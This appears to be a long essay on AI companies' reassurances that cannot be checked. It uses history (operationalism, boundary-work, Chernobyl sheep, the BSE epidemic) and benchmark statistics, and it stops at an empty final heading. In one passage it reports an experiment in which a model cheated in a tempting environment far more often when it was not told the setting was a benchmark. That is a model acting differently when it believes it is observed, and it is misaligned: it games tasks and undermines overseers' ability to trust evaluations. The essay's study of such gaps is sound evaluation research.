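# When AI researchers reassure the public with concepts they cannot measure

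## What makes a reassurance impossible to check?

A reassurance is a public statement, true or not, meant to make people worry less about a hazard. Governments and scientists issue reassurances about food, medicines and earthquakes, and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now issue them about their own products. Many reassurances rely on words such as "safe", "remote risk" or "aligned" (an aligned AI system pursues what its developers or users intend), and there is no agreed test for any of the three. Some reassurances turn out to be right, but two official ones that failed are closely relevant to AI. During the epidemic of mad cow disease, the British government insisted that beef was safe, and in the days before the earthquake of April 2009, residents of the Italian city of L'Aquila heard a calming message.

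An AI example is the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with its rival OpenAI on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". A shopkeeper who takes card payments online can read that as a promise that nobody will break into her accounts this week, while a hospital patient whose encrypted records crossed the internet yesterday can read it as a promise that they will stay private. These promises differ because an eavesdropper can copy encrypted data now and wait for a way to read it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning that the US National Security Agency issued three days before the joint statement. The agency said that adversaries were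 already doing this, and spoke of "a significant threat".

So the promise may hold for the shopkeeper but fail for the patient. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), which takes its title from a US official's attempt to calm people, reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how bad the news was. Outsiders cannot check for themselves because the companies are not publishing their methods, presumably to keep them from attackers.

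### From a word to a test

The demand that a speaker say what would count as a test has a history in physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before him, and every known pressure gauge broke down under them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) connects this problem with a question he took up in a 1927 book, which was what a concept means where nobody has a way to measure it. Bridgman answered that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the steps used to measure it. His main example was length. We measure a table with a ruler, and the distance to the Moon by timing a light signal there and back. For a distant star we can do neither, and rely on a long chain of inference. Bridgman held that these are, strictly, different concepts, and that we may call them all "length"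 only if the methods agree wherever we can use more than one.

Philosophers eventually found this view, operationalism, far too strict. Donald Gillies stressed that if the ruler defines length, it makes no sense to ask whether the ruler measures length well. Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with endless separate concepts of length and temperature. Einstein, whose work had inspired Bridgman, denied that every assertion in a theory needs its own test. Physicists reason usefully about the stress inside a solid body, for example, though it is connected to measurement only indirectly. Bridgman later conceded that his formula, taken out of context, was "obviously going too far".

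To operationalize a concept is to state what observation or measurement would show whether it applies, while treating that statement as partial and open to revision. The psychologist Edward Tolman did this when he measured hunger in his experiments by the time since the last feeding. He used the hours as a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one wants to know, and did not think they were hunger itself. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept that its users say it measures. As a measure of hunger, hours without food probably have high construct validity for a healthy rat and lower validity for a sick one.

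A concept can therefore be meaningful without a single defining test, so calling a system safe can be meaningful even if no instrument measures safety. The objection to an uncheckable reassurance is only that the speaker asks people to worry less without telling them what would be a reason to start worrying again.

Safety is hard to measure even when people try in earnest. Researchers test AI models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who build safety benchmarks, points out that testers can usually say what a correct answer is in mathematics, but what counts as harm depends on values and on the setting. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of chemistry, where the ability that makes a model a good tutor also helps someone who wants to do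 damage.

### Five cases that people confuse

Some words have no settled definition. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a collection of about 70 definitions of "intelligence". One research team judged OpenAI's GPT-4 an early version of artificial general intelligence (a term that also has competing definitions), while the AI researcher Yann LeCun has said that current systems are not as smart as a household cat. According to Nguyen, such people are looking at different facets of one word. Saying that a system "isn't really intelligent" may calm an audience, but it doesn't rule out any particular event. Benchmarks for language models often have the same problem. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 of them and found that more than half rested on contested definitions or on none.

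Elsewhere the speaker does have a definition, and the audience hears another. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" around its chatbot ChatGPT and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", according to Axios (2025), in *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes mitigation as retraining the model and changing the product "to reduce unsafe outcomes". A worried parent may well hear that the danger is over. "That's all fixed now!" was the sarcastic paraphrase in Gizmodo's *Lord Forgive Me, It's Time to Go Back to the Old ChatGPT*. ("Safe", in the mouths of British officials talking about beef, had the same double life.)

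A proxy can also take the place of the property that people care about. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that in OpenAI's tests of this work, the share of responses that followed the company's rules rose from 77 to 91 percent for prompts about suicide, from 27 to 92 percent for psychosis and from 50 to 97 percent for emotional dependence. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses, which lends the proxy some validity, but the figures measure only the text of the responses. Whether fewer people come to harm depends on how good the rules are and on what people do after reading. Yu and colleagues describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy", in which testers first turn safety into a set of scenarios and then turn the scenarios into a score. Halving a toxicity score need not halve anyone's exposure to harm. According to *Searching for "Harmful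 Refusal"* (2026), HELM Safety, a widely cited test suite, averages five benchmarks into one number, which readers commonly take for the safety of the model.

"We have seen no evidence of harm" is reassuring only if someone looked in a way that would have found the harm. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only risks that the designers specified beforehand, and 143 use single, isolated exchanges with the model. Yet Gizmodo noted that OpenAI had admitted its safeguards can "degrade" over long conversations. A company could run thousands of single-exchange tests, miss that fault, and truthfully report no evidence of it.

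A claim that nobody has tested is different from one that nobody can test, although the two sound much the same to a listener. For example, anyone with access to the model can test the claim that "the safeguards work as well in a long conversation as in a short one" by running both kinds and counting the failures. OpenAI eventually reported that an updated model was over 95 percent reliable in longer, harder conversations. Many benchmarks also rest on untested claims. Developers published a little under half of the 445 in Bean's review without any argument or evidence that they measure what they are supposed to. Other researchers can still check this afterwards. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does so for 56 benchmarks, including safety ones, by looking at whether their scores agree with tests of the same concept and diverge from tests of different ones.

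One good measurement can settle a claim that is merely untested, but a speaker can defend an uncheckable reassurance even when a critic presents someone who was harmed. The speaker can answer that the machine still isn't *really* intelligent, that "mitigated" never meant "ended", that the test score has not changed, or that there was no evidence at the time. Each answer may be honest, and the speaker can give any of them without admitting that the original statement was false. The critic has to win an argument about a word, or find someone to pay for a better test, before the harm counts as evidence against the statement. The cryptography statement is hard to classify, because even if the companies defined "immediate", only people who hold the withheld methods could do the measuring.

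### What 300 clean trials can support

Suppose a company replaces "the model is safe" with the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 sessions produce a specific harm that observers can recognize, such as a reply that urges a user to stop taking prescribed medicine. Its testers run 300 sessions and never see that harm. If the sessions are independent and the true rate is 1 percent, the chance of this result is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. Higher rates would make it even less likely, so 1 percent is an upper 95% confidence bound on the true rate.

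The shortcut, called the "rule of three", is to divide three by the number of trials. The statistician Hanley described it in a 1983 paper titled "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a series of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

The trials barely support the company's claim. But at a million sessions a day, a failure rate of 1 percent would mean 10,000 failures daily. That is the upper limit. The true number may be a dozen, or none, but 300 trials are too few to distinguish those from several thousand. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the testers would need three million trials without a failure. Low rates also add up in real products. Yu and colleagues estimate that 4.2 percent of US teenagers' ChatGPT conversations about self-injury,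 or roughly 100,000 exchanges a month, get a reply below their standard for empathy and understanding. That estimate depends partly on assumptions about how often teenagers use the product, and it is not a count of people harmed.

Instead of a ceiling, the company could offer a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that it should, using everything it knew before the trials. Even if it assumes it knew nothing, it must choose how to express that ignorance, and the choice changes the estimate. After 300 clean trials, two standard choices, a uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, give expected failure rates of 1 in 302 and 1 in 602, or about 3,300 and 1,700 failures a day. If earlier versions of the model failed once in 1,000 sessions, and the testers give that record the weight of 1,000 trials, the estimate drops to 1 in 1,300,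 but listeners must then trust the company's account of its earlier models.

All this arithmetic assumes that the 300 sessions resemble the million, which often nobody has checked. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that in Bean's review, 27 percent of benchmarks drew at least partly on convenience samples, meaning test items that were easy to get, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Yu and colleagues show how much the mix of requests matters. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of hateful or toxic ones, but hateful requests are nearly three times as common in a large collection of real chats. Multiplying the unrefused share by how common the requests are gives an expected exposure of about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. Correcting for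 the mix can also favour the company, since testers deliberately pick nasty prompts that most users never send.

The model must also behave in a test as it does in use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in comparable real situations. All six had lower success rates in the tests, so the tests made the models look worse than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated changed little, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the other if it was wrong.

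A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that a model may fail more often in use than in tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment that tempts it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7 percent. The pseudonymous author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. But if failures in use ran at nearly five times the tested rate, the ceiling of 10,000 a day would become nearly 50,000, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

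Even a flawless set of trials would cover only harm X. If a company passes them and then announces that its model is safe, the public will expect the model to be safe from other harms too. Eventually someone will be harmed in a way that nobody tested for. The company can cite its 300 trials, but people will remember that it called the model safe, and they may lose trust in the company and in everyone else who speaks for AI.

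## How do scientists come to speak for what is safe?

Most people who hear that a food or a machine is safe cannot test the claim, so they must decide whose word to take, and today they usually take a scientist's. Scientists had to win that authority from other people who claimed to understand nature. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn described how they did so. Philosophers had long searched for the property that separates science from everything else. Gieryn asked what scientists say in public about the difference and what they gain by saying it. He used the term "boundary-work" for scientists' public efforts to distinguish science from non-science.

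### Priests, engineers and phrenologists

Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, who lectured on science to the Victorian public at the Royal Institution in London. Jobs and laboratories for scientists were scarce, and the churches had great influence over education. In a national crisis, such as the cattle plague of 1865, the government would ask the Church of England to call a day of prayer. When the young Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. Tyndall backed a trial to compare one hospital's death rates before and after the whole country began praying for its patients, but nobody ran it. He contrasted science with the clergy's claims by describing it as practical and empirical, a matter of checking theories against facts.

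Engineers posed a different problem for Tyndall, because many Britons believed that self-taught men in workshops had invented the steam engine and the telegraph, which made state funding for research hard to justify. So he told audiences that science was theoretical and not pursued for profit. He said brewers had learned "the conditions, not the reasons, of success", and could not explain why a batch went sour. When people wanted practical results, he asked them what the practical value of Homer's *Iliad* was.

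Tyndall therefore presented science as useful when he argued with priests and as above mere usefulness when he argued with engineers. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of dishonesty, because science is both, and Tyndall emphasized the side that suited the occasion. This approach did not always work. When the government preferred the engineers' advice on lighting its lighthouses, Tyndall resigned as its scientific adviser in protest. But by 1914 civil research was receiving £2 million a year in public money, and Gieryn thinks rhetoric like Tyndall's helped.

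In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, anatomists and phrenologists disputed who could call himself a scientist. Phrenologists such as George Combe judged people's characters from the bumps on their skulls. The city's anatomists accused Combe of having religious and political ambitions, appealing to popular opinion rather than to experts, and holding a theory too vague to test. One critic complained that it "may often escape from direct refutation". Combe claimed that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men. The philosopher William Hamilton tried to refute this, and his experiments pointed the other way. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, so Hamilton's measurements were irrelevant. A speaker can escape refutation in the same way when "safe" has no agreed test. Combe failed to get a university chair, and phrenologists could not get their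 work into the main scientific societies.

Gieryn's last case is much closer to a modern reassurance. In 1982 American officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American research to build weapons, and the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an optics conference. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that open scientific communication had been "a very small part of this transfer" to the Soviet Union, and that spies and illegal exporters were more to blame. To make this argument, the panel drew a sharp line between basic research at universities and the technology that others make from it. But elsewhere in the report, when explaining why science deserved support, it said that America's technological lead rested on that basic research.

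Each case shows a different use of boundary-work. Tyndall wanted to extend scientists' authority, the anatomists wanted to expel a rival (as AI researchers do when they dismiss a worry as science fiction), and the Academy's panel wanted to keep the government from controlling research. The last matters most for reassurance, because separating making knowledge from using it also shifts the blame for any harm to the users.

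### Who decides what counts as harm?

By the 1970s scientists had so much authority that governments wanted their backing. American regulators had to justify expensive rules to companies that could sue them, so they turned to committees of outside scientists. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, showed in *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* (1987) that everyone with a stake in such decisions tries to draw the line between science and policy where it suits them. Where the line falls determines whether experts or officials get to answer a question.

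One such dispute concerned ozone, a pollutant that irritates the lungs. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) recounts how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed its ozone limit in the late 1970s, and its official advisers found fault with the data and the reasoning. The EPA then went to a second, friendlier panel. It also argued that the meaning of "adverse health effect" was a policy matter, which its official advisers had no right to review.

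The agency had a point, though a convenient one. Suppose that at a certain ozone level some joggers get a sore throat and a few people with asthma end up in hospital. Scientists can measure how often each happens, but no measurement will tell them whether the law should protect people from sore throats. On the other hand, somebody who knows nothing about lungs can't say whether a small drop in breathing capacity is trivial or the start of something worse. The manoeuvre brought the EPA a lawsuit. At the next review it let its advisers discuss the definition, and they came round to supporting its approach. (It had also improved its methods in the meantime, so the friendlier procedure can't take all the credit.)

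A panel that advised the US Food and Drug Administration on sulfites, which keep food from discolouring, used the word "safe" better. It concluded that permitted doses were safe for the general population but posed a risk of "unpredictable severity" to especially sensitive people, a distinction that a shopper with asthma badly needs to know. At first it recommended warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, the food industry and researchers, it decided that labels would not protect everybody and called for bans on some uses, such as on fresh produce at salad bars. The agency agreed, and hardly anyone objected.

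Jasanoff concludes that scientists and officials should work through such borderline questions together, because pretending to separate the two only creates conflict. Her evidence is four cases, which is suggestive at best. In *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, Jasanoff (1992) also documents why experts might avoid being explicit. When the EPA wrote down how it decided that a chemical causes cancer, it began in 1972 with seven principles, for the pesticide DDT. By 1975 it had seventeen, and by 1985 the White House science office had issued thirty-one. Each written assumption gave industry lawyers, rival agencies or academic critics something to attack. By the mid-1980s, scientific opinion on cancer risk was divided along much the same lines as environmental politics.

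In 1983 the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, admitted that science could not identify a safe level for many pollutants, so the agency could no longer tell people "you are home free with an adequate margin of safety". This was honest but offered little comfort, which gives an official who wants to calm people, or a committee that wants to finish its report, good reason to prefer less blunt language.

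### What a vague word does for a committee

Nine scientists advising a government on a new food preservative might disagree about its safety. Four think it harms nobody. Three expect about twenty serious allergic reactions a year across the country and consider that acceptable in exchange for fresher food. Two think the studies are too poor to show anything. They will never agree on how many people it would harm, but they can all sign a statement that there is "no evidence of a significant risk", because none of them has to say how large a risk would be significant or how good the evidence would have to be.

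The government publishes the statement. A restaurant owner concludes that he can use the preservative freely, and the mother of a boy with severe allergies concludes that her son will not react to it. A health official reads it as "a few reactions, not many", which is what three of the nine meant. Nobody asks the committee to clarify, because everyone has already found an acceptable answer in the statement.

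A minister then announces that scientists have found the preservative safe. The estimate of twenty reactions was scientific, and the committee was the right body to make it. But whether fresher food is worth twenty reactions depends on who should suffer for whose benefit, and a chemist has no special standing to settle that. Because the minister has presented the answer as a scientific finding, officials can tell the boy's mother that she is arguing with science when she objects to the trade-off.

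The public can be misled about what scientists consider safe without anyone lying. Advisory committees sometimes decide privately that a precaution is unworkable and leave it out of their advice. *Patronising Joe Public* (Wynne, 1996) reports that Richard Southwood, whose committee advised the British government on mad cow disease, recalled leaving out one precaution because "We felt it was a no-goer". Ministers could then say that scientists had not thought it necessary.

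Scientists can also decide which simplifications of their work are acceptable. Hilgartner (1990), in *The dominant view of popularization*, argued that no clear line separates genuine knowledge from simplified versions of it. He was disputing the usual view that researchers first produce the knowledge and journalists or officials then simplify it, with any difference from the original counting as a distortion. He used the example of a 1981 estimate by the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto that diet accounted for about 35 percent of American cancer deaths, with a plausible range of 10 to 70 percent. A government report that gives only the 35 percent figure has already simplified the science before any newspaper reports it.

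Hilgartner thinks the usual picture survives because it is useful to scientists, who can use it to approve some simplifications as appropriate and condemn others as distortion. A scientist who tells a television audience that a product is safe may drop just as many qualifications as a reporter who writes that experts can't rule out harm. But the scientist can more easily accuse the reporter of distortion than the reporter can accuse the scientist.

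### Three weeks in Cumbria

On 20 June 1986, eight weeks after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, the British agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, told Parliament that he was banning the movement and slaughter of sheep in Cumbria, in north-west England, and north Wales for 21 days. Heavy rain had washed radioactive caesium onto the hills there. According to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, he told shoppers there was "no reason for anyone to be concerned" about food on sale. He told farmers that caesium levels would drop before the lambs went to market, and that he would shrink the restricted areas once tests confirmed "the expected fall".

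The ban was meant to protect shoppers by keeping lamb above 1,000 becquerels of caesium per kilogram off the market. For farmers, it began as a 21-day order and was repeatedly extended. In July, as Hansard records, the government released more than 1,200 Cumbrian holdings but kept the rest under restriction for another three weeks. Farming News' *Chernobyl restrictions to be lifted after 26 years* reports that the controls initially affected 9,800 holdings and 4 million sheep across the United Kingdom, and that 327 farms in north Wales and eight in Cumbria were still under them when officials announced that they would end on 1 June 2012.

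The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed Cumbrian farmers for *Misunderstood misunderstanding*. The scientists had expected the soil to bind the caesium, as clay soils do. But the acid, peaty soil of the fells kept it available to the grass, so the sheep went on eating it. The experts also gave advice that made little sense to hill farmers, such as feeding the sheep straw. They knew about radioactivity but not about hill farming, and were slow to ask the farmers.

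Sellafield, a nuclear site on the Cumbrian coast, had suffered a serious fire in 1957. An opposition member asked Jopling whether all the contamination came from Chernobyl. He replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes in the lambs matched the Chernobyl fallout and that the contamination had nothing to do with Sellafield. Many farmers doubted this. They could not measure isotopes, but they had lived beside Sellafield for decades and remembered how little the authorities had told them about the fire. Wynne argues that people judge scientific advice partly by their relationship with the institution that gives it.

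### Why explaining the facts is not enough

The Cumbrian farmers learned a great deal about caesium over the years, and much of it gave them reasons to trust the experts less. Their experience fits poorly with the way officials often explain such distrust, which sociologists call the deficit model. In this model, the public worries about the wrong things because it lacks knowledge, and experts can restore confidence by teaching it the facts.

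Wynne says that people are mostly asking whether those in charge are trustworthy, and that officials wrongly picture them as hysterical and demanding zero risk. Trustworthiness is a sensible thing to ask about for anyone who can't inspect the hazard. A listener who has no test for "safe" uses the speaker's record as a proxy. More facts about the hazard won't help much if the listener doubts the person presenting them.

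Reassuring the public can go wrong even when the experts are right. Stilgoe (2007) observed in *Three words we should like to hear* that during the British controversy over the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, the government and its experts kept repeating the facts while parents were asking about uncertainty. Some parents feared that the vaccine caused autism, which it did not. Correct information was necessary, but it did not answer all of the parents' questions.

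*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives mixed evidence for the deficit model, which holds that public worry comes mainly from ignorance. It compares answers that 4,260 AI researchers gave in the summer of 2024 with a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. This counts against the deficit model, which would predict that researchers have different worries. But only 9 percent of the researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, against 28 percent of the public. Knowledge could explain some of that gap, and so could the fact that researchers make their living from AI. Fewer than 8 percent of the researchers invited responded, so the sample may also be unusual.

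Ignorance causes some mistaken fears, and people who refuse a safe vaccine can do serious harm. But the deficit model fails as a general explanation of distrust because it treats every doubt about an expert as a misunderstanding of the subject. An institution that accepts the model will respond to distrust by publishing another leaflet and never examine its own conduct.

### Who is surest?

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argued that confidence in a technology does not grow steadily with knowledge of it, contrary to what the deficit model suggests. He had studied how accurately American nuclear missiles could hit their targets. The engineers who built the guidance systems knew how many assumptions went into each accuracy figure, while officers and officials who relied on the missiles tended to take the figure as given. Opponents of the missile programme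 and people who favoured bombers doubted it. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, complained that nobody had ever tested the missiles rigorously.

People who are committed to a technology but do not produce the knowledge about it are less uncertain about it than either the researchers or the people furthest from the research. This pattern is called the certainty trough, because uncertainty plotted against distance from the research starts high, dips and rises again. The people in the trough are often the ones who reassure the public, such as ministers, chief executives and spokesmen. They may sincerely be more certain than the researchers whose work they are describing.

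O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment" in AI. This goes further than their data, because they surveyed only researchers and not the managers, investors or officials one step away. They therefore could not detect a trough in uncertainty among those groups, even if there is one. They did find that researchers disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, with 51 percent agreeing that it is and 24 percent disagreeing. But this doesn't show that individual researchers are uncertain, since those on both sides could be sure of their answers.

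People who work closely with a system can also miss its faults. Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who work with them, and found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting the shortcomings of their own models. She also found it hard to distinguish producers from users, because many groups contribute to a large climate model. The people who built a system are therefore not necessarily the best judges of its weaknesses. The trough is a reason to ask how a confident speaker knows something, and whether the people who did the work would describe it the same way.

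### When the line is in the right place

Boundary-work can serve someone's interests and still defend a true claim. The Edinburgh anatomists had reputations and teaching posts to protect, and they were right that bumps on the skull do not reveal character. Combe did boundary-work for phrenology too, comparing himself to Galileo and telling audiences to judge it for themselves. If people do boundary-work whether they are right or wrong, we can learn very little about who is right from the fact that they do it.

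A speaker reveals more by changing a definition to suit their needs, as the Academy's panel did when it separated basic research from weapons in one argument and joined them in another. The panel may well have been right that university research gave the Soviet Union very little, but a reader should ask for evidence about the leaks themselves rather than rely on the word "basic".

In 2002 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans objected more broadly that their colleagues had become very good at showing how experts construct their authority, but had little to say about whose technical judgement a society should rely on. Some people do know more than others about a given question, usually because they have long experience of it. They argued that the Cumbrian farmers deserved a hearing on sheep and fells because they were experts on them, although they had no formal qualifications. Their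 experience did not make them experts on isotope ratios, and a shopper in London had no expertise in either subject. Collins and Evans would therefore still distinguish expert from lay judgement, but by experience instead of qualifications.

Jasanoff and Wynne both objected that this approach starts too late, after someone has already decided what the technical question is. The two sides disagree less about a case like ozone than their quarrel suggests. Lung researchers should estimate how many joggers will lose how much lung function at a given level of ozone, and a vote would not improve the estimate. Whether that loss is "adverse" depends partly on its effect on the body and partly on what the public will tolerate, so the joggers should have some say in it.

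## What did "beef is safe" mean during the BSE epidemic?

For six years, ministers and government doctors told British shoppers that beef was safe to eat, but gave them no say in how much risk was acceptable. They didn't explain how much risk they had thought "safe" allowed until a later public inquiry.

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, leaves microscopic holes in a cow's brain and is always fatal. British officials acknowledged the first cases in November 1986. The microbiologist Hugh Pennington described BSE's family of diseases in his review of the inquiry's report for the London Review of Books. Their infectious agents survive extreme heat, radiation and months in formaldehyde, and most researchers think these agents are misfolded proteins. The family includes scrapie, which has afflicted sheep for about 250 years, and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a very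 rare and fatal brain disease in people. Cattle were catching BSE from feed containing the ground-up remains of other animals. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from cattle.

### A "remote" risk

*‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, a critical history by van Zwanenberg and Millstone, reports that in early 1988 a senior official at the Ministry of Agriculture told colleagues that "we cannot say there is no risk". Farmers were still selling most of their visibly sick cattle for human food. Paying them to destroy those animals instead would have cost about £1.5 million, but the ministry was responsible for the prosperity of farming as well as the safety of food, and it feared for beef exports.

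The ministry did not tell Donald Acheson, the government's Chief Medical Officer, about the disease until March 1988. At his insistence, the government appointed a small committee under Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. At its first meeting, the committee told the government to keep visibly sick cattle out of food.

In February 1989 Southwood's committee reported that the risk to people "appeared remote". The committee added that it had very little evidence, and that if it was wrong "the implications would be extremely serious". A reader who took both statements seriously would have wanted precautions and a great deal of research. But the inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, found that officials cited the report until 1996 as if it had shown the risk was remote.

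The committee was optimistic largely because people had been eating sheep with scrapie for at least two centuries, and researchers had found no sign that it gave them CJD. If BSE was scrapie that had got into cattle through their feed, beef should be as harmless as mutton.

This argument assumed that BSE had come from sheep, but its origin was still unclear when the inquiry reported. Even if it had come from sheep, experiments published in 1987 indicated that nobody could predict which animals a strain of scrapie would infect once it had jumped to a new species. Two centuries of eating mutton were therefore little evidence about whether scrapie that had passed through cattle could infect people. Researchers could have tested part of the argument by feeding scrapie-infected material to cattle to see whether they developed BSE. Britain did not begin that experiment until 1996, according to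 van Zwanenberg and Millstone, or 1997, according to Pennington.

The government had also kept anyone who had worked on these diseases off Southwood's committee. Southwood said this was to avoid people involved in the controversy over what the infectious agent was. Pennington thinks the exclusion almost certainly prolonged the public's exposure, because Alan Dickinson, who had spent his career on scrapie, would have been an awkward and useful member.

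### What could anyone have measured?

A scientist estimating the risk from a burger in 1989 would have had to guess how often burgers contained infected tissue, how much of the agent the tissue held, and how likely that amount was to infect a person. No test could reliably detect BSE in a live animal before it showed symptoms. Nobody knew which parts of a cow were free of the agent, or whether any dose was too small to infect a person.

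Counting sick people would not have shown whether beef was safe either, at least for years, because these diseases incubate so slowly. Clare Tomkins, whose father gave evidence to the inquiry, became a vegetarian in 1985, when she was 13, and fell ill with the human form of BSE in October 1996. If beef infected her, she had carried the disease for more than ten years without symptoms. In June 1992, the national unit that counted CJD cases reported that it had found no evidence of any change in CJD since BSE appeared. That was accurate, but the unit would probably have reported the same thing even if thousands of people had already been infected.

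The ministry could, however, have estimated how many infected animals people were eating by examining brains from a random sample of apparently healthy cattle at slaughterhouses. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone say that the laboratories existed and the cost would have been fairly low. Yet when they wrote, Britain had done only one such survey, in 1999, and it covered only cattle that could not legally be sold for food. Inspectors could also have made unannounced visits to check whether slaughterhouses were following the rules. When they did so in 1995, 48 percent of the slaughterhouses were breaking them.

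### A ban that was both unnecessary and complete

Those rules mattered because the government's case for beef had come to depend on them. In November 1989 it banned the sale of the brain, spinal cord and certain other offal of cattle over six months old as human food. Ministry scientists and outside advisers made sure senior officials understood that the ban was meant to reduce people's exposure to BSE, not end it. The officials had chosen the banned parts because they were easy for butchers to remove and fetched little money. Lymph nodes and the nerves that run through meat were almost certainly infectious too, but removing them all was impractical. Liver probably carried a little of the agent, but it was valuable. By one estimate, people had also eaten about 30,000 cattle with BSE between the summer of 1988 and the start of the ban, counting only animals in which the disease had run half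 or more of its usual course before symptoms.

The ministry described the ban differently in public. In a press release of May 1990, it said the ban went beyond the scientific advice and would "fully protect the public" from a "remote and theoretical risk". It thus presented the ban both as more than was needed and as the reason people need not worry.

A slaughterhouse worker who hears that a rule is unnecessary has little reason to be careful with the saw. A representative of the people who enforced the ban later said it had seemed like "a bit of window dressing". The scientists advising the government didn't know how badly the ban was working. Farmers Weekly's *Scientists ‘pressured’ to proclaim British beef safe* (1998) reports that David Tyrrell, a virologist who chaired the government's permanent advisory committee on BSE from 1990, told the inquiry that the committee's members had received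 "a falsely reassuring picture" of the controls.

### Three days in May

In May 1990 vets identified a similar brain disease in a domestic cat. Cats do not catch scrapie, so if the cat had caught BSE from its food, BSE could infect an animal that scrapie could not, which would weaken the comparison with mutton. Acheson did not know at first whether this had happened or whether cats had always had a rare disease of their own. He recalled in his *Witness Statement* (1998) to the inquiry that he had called an emergency meeting of Tyrrell's committee for 17 May and had hoped to say nothing in public before then.

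The newspapers didn't wait, and Humberside County Council stopped serving beef in its schools. On 15 May Tyrrell, who was on holiday, agreed by telephone to a draft answer for Parliament saying that the risk to people remained remote and that adults and children could eat beef "with confidence". The same day the agriculture minister, John Gummer, said in a press release that British beef was "perfectly safe". His ministry told the head of the National Consumer Council in writing that people could eat it with "complete confidence". At 6 p.m. the Department of Health told hospitals that everyone could eat beef "safely".

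Acheson used the same word in his own statement on 16 May, which the press office headlined "British Beef is Safe". He went further in front of reporters, saying there was "no risk" in eating it. The Independent reported that he told the inquiry he had meant there was no scientific justification for avoiding beef, but he admitted that his experts had told him the risk was remote. He also told the inquiry, the newspaper reported, that he had come under pressure to call beef safe.

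In two days the government had gone from saying the risk was remote to saying there was none. The only new evidence was the cat, which was a reason to think the risk was greater.

Tyrrell's committee met on 17 May and was happy to endorse Acheson's written statement that people could eat beef safely. But that month the committee also advised that it "would not be justified to state categorically that there was no risk". Van Zwanenberg and Millstone compare this advice with Gummer's statement to the House of Commons on 7 June that there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe".

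In July the committee sent Acheson its full reasoning. It called the risk from beef "minute", partly because the law required slaughterhouses to remove the banned offal. An earlier draft had said that some types of offal still on sale had occasionally shown low levels of infectivity in other animals, and that no scientist could give an absolute guarantee of safety. The official who forwarded the paper told ministers that the "most potentially inflammatory" passages had been removed.

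Several local directors of public health telephoned the Department of Health in May to complain that Acheson had gone too far by telling people that beef carried no risk. Acheson replied in his witness statement that this "was not in fact what I had said", which is true of the written text but not of what he said at the news conference. He added that he would never have approved "perfectly safe". He could not remember why he had chosen "safely" over Tyrrell's "with confidence", and wondered whether it had been a compromise with Gummer's phrase.

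### A safe driver

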